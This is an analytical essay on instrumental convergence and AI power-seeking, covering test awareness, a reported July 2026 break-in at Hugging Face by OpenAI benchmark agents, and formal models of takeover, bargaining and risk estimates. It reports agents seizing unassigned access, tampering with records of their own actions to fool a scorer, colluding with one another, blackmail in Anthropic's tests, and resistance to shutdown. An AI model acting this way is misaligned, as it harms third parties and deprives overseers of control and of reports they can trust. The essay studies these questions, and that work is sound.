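Models that recognise a test may behave better or worse in it. Identifying the shutdown message as a possible puzzle seems to have made Gemini less compliant. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Results from obviously artificial tests could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

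The problem of models recognising tests is growing as models improve. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). A low rate of bad behaviour in a newer model may mean that its training worked, or that it has become better at noticing when it is being tested.

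### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed the episode as a test of power-seeking. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

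OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. Each was supposed to work alone and solve its task in one specified way. The benchmark accidentally included impossible tasks. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs couldn't be broken into in the specified way. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents and set up a shared message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of the already public GPT-5.6 Sol.

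The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail anyone who hadn't used the approved method. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool it. No such check existed, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

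The agents sought resources and control that nobody had assigned them. They obtained better internet access, built shared tools and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed an interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it on a small scale. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to deceive the scorer and not the staff, but staff would have read the same records.

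Unclear instructions can't explain much of this, because the agents knew which method they were supposed to use. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. At least one refused, calling it malicious. All 533 had already found the board, where most of the discussion was about cheating, so we can't tell from them how many of the tens of thousands of other agents would have joined.

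METR's account has limits. Its investigators had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and caught them making mistakes. OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove confidential details, though METR says no removal affected its conclusions except where the report notes it.

### What the attack says about convergence

Supporters of Bostrom's thesis see the attack as the clearest example so far. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026 that the agents often improved their position without a specific plan to cheat with it. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. She summed up their attitude as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action", and said that earlier cases of AI cheating had shown much less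 of it.

This fits premise 4 closely. Like the o3 models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, so a final goal as modest as passing a test was apparently enough.

A sceptic can attribute much of the same behaviour to training. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some cases. Several said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Agents that find a message board and start helping may therefore be repeating behaviour that training rewarded, with little fresh reasoning about what would serve their goal. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it was habit.

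Survival is the item on Bostrom's list that fits the evidence worst. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left, or with records that they thought already disqualified them, and pointed out that such agents had nothing to lose. An agent that can no longer pass has no instrumental reason to protect its run, so Bostrom can explain why it would risk the run, but not why it would help the others unless it wanted them to succeed.

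Perhaps it did, since the agents were mostly copies of one model and may have shared a final goal. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. The agent should run the experiment if it values every agent's success equally, since it would gain three expected passes and lose only 0.02, but it should refuse if it values only its own success. However, METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, which may be a trained habit rather than the result of such a calculation.

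### Is the thesis too vague to test?

If self-protection and self-sacrifice can both count as examples of instrumental convergence, it is fair to ask what would count as evidence against it. Arepo (2026) takes up this complaint in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the concept has been defined so murkily that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo suspects that nobody can fix it, and thinks that on the most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. The essay also objects to how people have applied the concept to the Hugging Face attack, and groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, which have usually failed.

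Bostrom refers to "a wide range" of goals and situations and to "many" agents, without saying how wide or how many. A supporter can therefore say that a model that resists shutdown had an instrumental reason, and that one that complies had another goal that mattered more.

Some supporters have made more definite predictions. Arbital's reference articles predicted that many convergent strategies would appear once a goal-directed agent broadly understood its own situation. Critics say that current models have that understanding and still accept shutdown when clearly asked. They also point out that models have become much more capable since OpenAI's o1 while, in their view, misbehaving less, although the thesis implies that more capable systems should find more ways to seek power. Defenders answer that developers may have reduced the tendency faster than growing ability has brought it out. That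 could be true, but nobody has measured either effect, so almost any trend would be compatible with the prediction.

Defenders have a better reply if they claim only that, all else being equal, a model will avoid shutdown more often when staying on would help with its task than when it wouldn't. This claim is testable, and the experiments above give mixed evidence for it. Gemini's results fit the claim. It complied immediately in 7 per cent of runs when shutdown would interrupt its task and in 100 per cent when the task was over, although conflicting instructions account for some of the gap. But the claim doesn't predict that Anthropic's models would go on blackmailing people after the researchers had removed the goal, and the peer-preservation results don't fit it either.

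The thesis is coherent, and its narrow form has a mixed record. Arepo's criticism applies to people who treat every case of an AI resisting control as confirmation of the thesis. It also applies to people who use the thesis to estimate how likely a takeover is, because a claim about "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals doesn't give a probability. The thesis can still be used more modestly, as a reason to check what a system would gain from more resources or less supervision before giving it a task.

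### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

A recent event bears on one of the oldest illustrations of convergence. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Russell and Norvig repeat the example in their textbook. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and nobody had proved it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

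*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude. Claude did not take over the Earth's resources to find it. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

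A machine able to prove the hypothesis will not inevitably seize the planet. But Minsky's machine differs from Claude in ways that matter to the argument, because it has one goal, would accept any harm to reach it, and has nobody directing it. Claude worked with a mathematician, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The permitted resources were also enough to solve the problem. Suppose a machine that cares only about the proof has a 0.9 chance of finding it with the computers it has been given. Seizing more would raise that to 0.99 if nobody intervened, but there is a 0.2 chance that people would stop the machine. Its chance of success would then be 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, so it leaves other people's computers alone. If its own computers gave it only a 0.05 chance, the same seizure would raise its chance to about 0.79, and it would have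 a strong reason to go ahead. Such a machine could therefore have behaved just as Claude did on this problem and very differently on a harder one.

Such a machine would also have less reason than Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent to keep acquiring resources after it succeeds, because Lean checks its proof line by line. The check leaves much less doubt to remove, though an agent that cared only about the proof could still find a reason to check Lean itself.

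The Hugging Face agents were closer to Minsky's machine in one respect. Many had tasks they couldn't complete by the permitted method and days to look for another way, and they ended up on other people's computers.

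## From seeking power to overriding human interests

The Hugging Face agents broke into another company's computers to pass a test. That is much less extreme than taking control of humanity, the outcome that most worries people who accept premise 6. Thorstad argues that predicting such an outcome requires a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. According to this claim, a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that their success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

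Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even though he could use the money. He also points out that hardly anyone tries to rule the world, which he thinks is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing.

Thorstad asks his opponents to prove more than they need to in one respect, because a single agent would be enough if nobody could stop it. Suppose companies run 1,000 different systems, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of having goals that would lead it to attempt a takeover. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system attempts a takeover is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But the attempt might well fail, since the other systems could help people stop it.

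Tarsney lists several reasons why a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. Its success might leave people powerless, which could be terrible in itself. It might use its power to achieve a final goal that is disastrous for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best way of gaining power might be to kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten it. The last reason could make even an agent with a harmless final goal dangerous.

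### When an agent would try to seize control

A simple model shows what an agent would have to weigh. Suppose a successful seizure of control is worth 1 to the agent, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to cooperate with people is worth c. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth p on average, so the agent makes one only if

p > c

For the pi-calculating agent, c = 0.1, because it could calculate a tenth as many decimals by cooperating with its owners as by overpowering them.

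An agent with c = 0.6 will attempt a seizure if its chance of success is 0.7. An agent with c = 0.95 won't attempt one at the same odds, because it already gets nearly everything it wants and would risk losing that for little gain. A system with a modest goal might have a c this high. A machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would have a c close to zero, since people would never let it do so.

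Now suppose the agent dislikes harming people, and that this makes any attempt worse by h, whether or not it succeeds. It then needs p to be greater than c + h:

| Value of cooperating | No aversion to harm | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.6 | Attempts if p > 0.6 | Attempts if p > 0.7 | Never attempts |
| c = 0.95 | Attempts if p > 0.95 | Never attempts | Never attempts |

A small aversion is enough to restrain an agent that does well by cooperating, but the aversion must be much larger if the agent does badly. If c + h is less than 1, a more capable agent might attempt what a weaker one with the same goals would not, because it would usually have a higher chance of success.

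Carlsmith (2025) describes the choice in similar terms in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. An AI goes "rogue" when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. Besides the chance of success and the AI's dislike of the necessary means, he includes how much it wants the power and fears failure. Suppose failure were worth −1 instead of 0, perhaps because people would retrain the AI to work against its old goal. An agent with c = 0.6 and no aversion to harm would then need a chance of success above 0.8 to go rogue.

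Carlsmith also considers raising c by rewarding cooperation, for example with computing power or help with something the AI wants. People may not know what it wants, and the AI may not believe they will deliver the reward. The reward must also make cooperation more attractive by a larger margin than it does rebellion, or the AI could use it to rebel. He is more optimistic about AIs whose goals are short-term or easily satisfied than about those that would always want more.

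In his earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith pointed out that the classic argument depends heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. In the model, this means p is close to 1. An aversion to harm also offers less protection when there are many routes to power, because an agent that refuses to kill might take control through fraud or persuasion.

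A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that even an easy takeover might not be worth it. The commenter notes that almost no one else on Earth fully shares their values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered them. This is a good reason to reject the idea that any difference in values leads to conflict. But the rest of the world has little to gain by overpowering one person, so the example is weaker evidence about an agent that could gain a great deal by overpowering everyone.

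Writers also disagree about how high p might become. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people suggest. He is responding to scenarios such as Ajeya Cotra's, in which rogue agents gain control of an AI company and of the development of later systems, while governments and armies come to depend on those systems. Steckler thinks poorly controlled military AI could do great harm well short of a takeover. The difficulty of overthrowing a government today is evidence against an early takeover, but it is weaker evidence against Cotra's scenario, where people have already handed much of their defense to the AI.

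### When trade is better than conflict

If power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, one agent can gain it without anyone else losing it. A better battery, for instance, lets everyone do more. Power over people and control of a fixed resource are different, because two agents can't both have the final say over the same person or steelworks. Tarsney found that the prospect of absolute power would tempt almost any agent that maximises expected utility, but two agents with conflicting goals can't both have it.

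Even when an agent's interests conflict with people's, it may gain more by trading with them than by taking their resources. Suppose a town does work worth five units a day to the paperclip machine, and the machine could get three units a day by using the town's land and electricity itself. It would then gain more by trading. If better robots raised the three units to 20, it would gain more by taking the land and electricity.

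Two parties can benefit from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. This principle, comparative advantage, gives a superintelligence a reason to trade with people who keep their property, but it doesn't show that trading would be better for the superintelligence than taking the property.

Fighting is usually wasteful, which gives both sides a reason to bargain. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of this argument in a 1995 paper about war between states. Suppose people and an AI are competing for 100 units of resources, a fight would destroy 20, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning, it can expect 48 units from a fight and people can expect 32. Any agreement that gives the AI between 48 and 68 units, and people the rest, is better for both than fighting.

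If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.99, people can expect only 0.8 units from a fight. The two sides could still reach an agreement, but the AI would leave people at most 20.8 units. If it could also win while destroying only one unit, it would leave them less than two. Both sides would still do better by bargaining than fighting, but people might not get enough to live on.

Fearon also explained why two states sometimes fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. A state that is becoming stronger can't easily assure its rival that it won't demand more later. People facing an AI whose chance of winning would soon rise from 0.6 to 0.99 would have reason to act early, and the AI would have reason to expect that. Carlsmith accepts that rewards make little difference to an AI that already dominates humanity, but thinks they could still influence less powerful ones.

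### One dominant agent or many rivals

Bostrom's singleton has no serious rivals to restrain it. If there were ten agents of similar strength, any one that tried to take over might have to defeat the other nine. Each would also benefit from rules protecting its property from the others. People might benefit from those rules too, particularly if the AIs depended on human courts and banks to enforce them.

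But rivalry among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak. European empires competed with each other for centuries while taking land from people in Africa and the Americas. Several AIs could agree to respect each other's property and divide up everyone else's. Competing agents that refused to take people's resources might also fall behind those that took them.

AIs built from the same model may not be rivals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were mostly copies of one model and worked together. A world with millions of AI agents could therefore have only a few distinct sets of goals, and the number of agents would be a poor guide to how well they would restrain each other.

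Carlsmith thinks a single superintelligence could plausibly gain a decisive advantage, especially if AI capabilities rise quickly, but he also thinks people may well be able to prevent this. He expects a broader kind of vulnerability to be much harder to avoid, one in which people stay in control only because AIs choose not to seek power or because efforts to restrain them succeed.

### Carlsmith's estimate

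Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021, is the best-known attempt to quantify the whole argument. He estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The systems he considered could outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business or hacking. They could also make and carry out plans, and they understood their own position in the world.

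He divided the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
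| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity is completely disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His last two premises correspond roughly to premise 6, and he gave them a combined probability of 38 per cent. He explained that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is very different from the complete disempowerment of humanity. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond after the first disasters, especially if AI capabilities improved slowly enough to give them time.

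Events since 2021 might also raise the original estimate. Many people would now consider the first two premises close to certain. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the other figures unchanged gives a product of 9.9 per cent.

Yudkowsky has criticised estimates of this kind for what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Slightly underestimating each premise can greatly lower the total. If all six of Carlsmith's premises had a probability of 90 per cent, the product would be 53 per cent, but at 80 per cent each it would be 26 per cent.

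A related difficulty is that the premises depend on each other. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, the later steps also become more likely, because capabilities would probably be rising quickly and institutions would be no more competent than they were during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be one in which AI is hard to control or one in which it is easy to control. Two premises each have a probability of 0.9 in the hard world and 0.1 in the easy one. Each then has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.25. The correct probability that both are true is

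0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

Learning that the first premise is true makes the hard world more likely, which raises the probability of the second premise from 0.5 to 0.82. Carlsmith's method allows for this because he estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities is valid. But it is hard to imagine fully what the world would be like if four uncertain premises had already turned out to be true.

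The total also leaves out disasters after 2070 and other routes to catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI systems to seize power. Counting these would make the overall danger from AI higher than the total. But the six numbers did not come from experiments, and a critic who thought two of them should be half as high would cut the total to a quarter.

### What people might lose

Carlsmith estimates a 95 per cent probability that the complete disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Whether that estimate is right depends partly on what people could no longer do. They might become much weaker than AI systems but still be able to do everything they can do now, much as people in a small country can live well beside a superpower. They might lose their influence over humanity's long-term future but keep control of their own lives. Or they might be unable to feed or defend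 themselves without the AI systems' permission.

Being weaker than AI would not necessarily be a catastrophe for humans, though it could lead to one. Complete dependence on an AI would be extremely dangerous even if it treated people well, because they could do nothing if it began to treat them badly. Losing influence over the long-term future is harder to judge. Most individuals have never had much of that influence, but humanity as a whole would lose the chance to correct its mistakes. It also matters whether people could get their power back. Thorstad notes that critics could distinguish notions of disempowerment, a subject the philosopher Adam Bales has examined, and question whether the most problematic kind will occur.

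Thorstad also mentions philosophers who might deny that even human extinction would be a catastrophe in the relevant sense. Some think the world is no worse if happy people never come into existence. Others argue that our descendants might suffer, or that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. These views could greatly reduce the importance of losing future generations, but they do little to reduce the importance of harm to people alive when an AI takes over. Premise 6 is only that there would be a serious conflict with human interests, so it could be true on any of these views.

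### The prediction of human extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, takes the most pessimistic position. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI will surpass human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal.

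In support of the first claim, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to playing it better than any human in three days. It adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that connecting ten times as many chips is easier than enlarging the human brain. These are good reasons not to expect progress to stop at human ability. They are weaker evidence about how easily an AI could take control of the world, since AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself millions of times in a game with fixed rules.

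Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence wouldn't need people as workers or find them worth trading with. They think it would probably kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's matter and energy for something else, or to keep them from building a rival superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) drew attention to that summer's rogue agents.

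In terms of the seizure model, MIRI expects p to be close to 1 and c and h to be too small to matter. If all this is true of a superintelligence without rivals, it is hard to avoid concluding that it would take control. Predicting human extinction requires a further assumption about its goals. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might take control but leave them the Earth, a tiny part of the resources it could eventually reach. MIRI's confidence in extinction therefore depends on training being very unlikely to produce even that much concern for people, and neither the orthogonality thesis nor instrumental convergence establishes this.

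### Bids for power that can't succeed

The seizure model assumes that an agent judges its chances correctly. Taylor, who worries about models that can hack well but plan badly, argues that this assumption could make people overlook an earlier danger. An agent with c = 0.6 should leave people in control if its chance of success is 0.001, but if it mistakenly believes its chance is 0.97, it will try to seize control.

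An agent might also value seeking power for its own sake, perhaps because of the character it has learned to play. If the attempt itself is worth b to the agent, it will try when p + b is greater than c. With c = 0.6 and b = 0.7, it will try even if it knows it cannot succeed.

An attempt to seize power can do a lot of damage even if it has no chance of succeeding. Suppose an agent plans to take over a country in ten steps, the third of which is to hack the electricity grid and shut it down. If it completes that step and fails at the fourth, people keep control of the country, but hospitals have still lost power. Training could make such an agent good at the third step, because it is easy to check whether a hack has worked, but much harder to check whether it would help a takeover succeed.

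Taylor expects this to create a period of danger before AI systems become capable enough for a bid for power to be rational. He therefore recommends focusing more on controlling which actions they can take. Making a takeover less likely to succeed deters only an agent that recognizes its poor chances, while cutting off access to the grid also stops an agent that misjudges them.

Such an attempt would seriously conflict with human interests, but it wouldn't confirm Bostrom's explanation of why agents seek power. It might warn people before a more capable system tried. The commenter on Carlsmith's draft doubted that such warnings would help much, predicting that people would superficially fix the immediate problem while the issue became a partisan argument.

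### Bostrom's view in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom still considers superintelligence dangerous, but he now puts more emphasis on what would be lost by not building it. In 2019 he called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, as Al-Sibai (2025) recalls in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. In 2025 he told the *London Standard* that "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be on track for AI as intelligent as humans.

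In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says that launching superintelligence carries "substantial risk", but he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which he attributes to Russell and others. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but the disease will do so if left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

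His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

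A high limit doesn't mean that people should accept a risk close to it. If x were 90 per cent, average life expectancy would rise to 140 years, but there would still be a nine-in-ten chance that everyone died immediately. Bostrom has said that the model isn't meant to show that such risks are acceptable, and his more complicated models include other considerations, such as the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. In those models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, it is best never to launch. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

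Yudkowsky and Soares instead want a global ban on advanced AI, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, and calls this position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of the paper, he said that he wouldn't endorse the narrower standard all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view. His models take the probability of catastrophe as given, so they address how much risk is worth taking and don't change his earlier argument about why a superintelligence might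 seek power.
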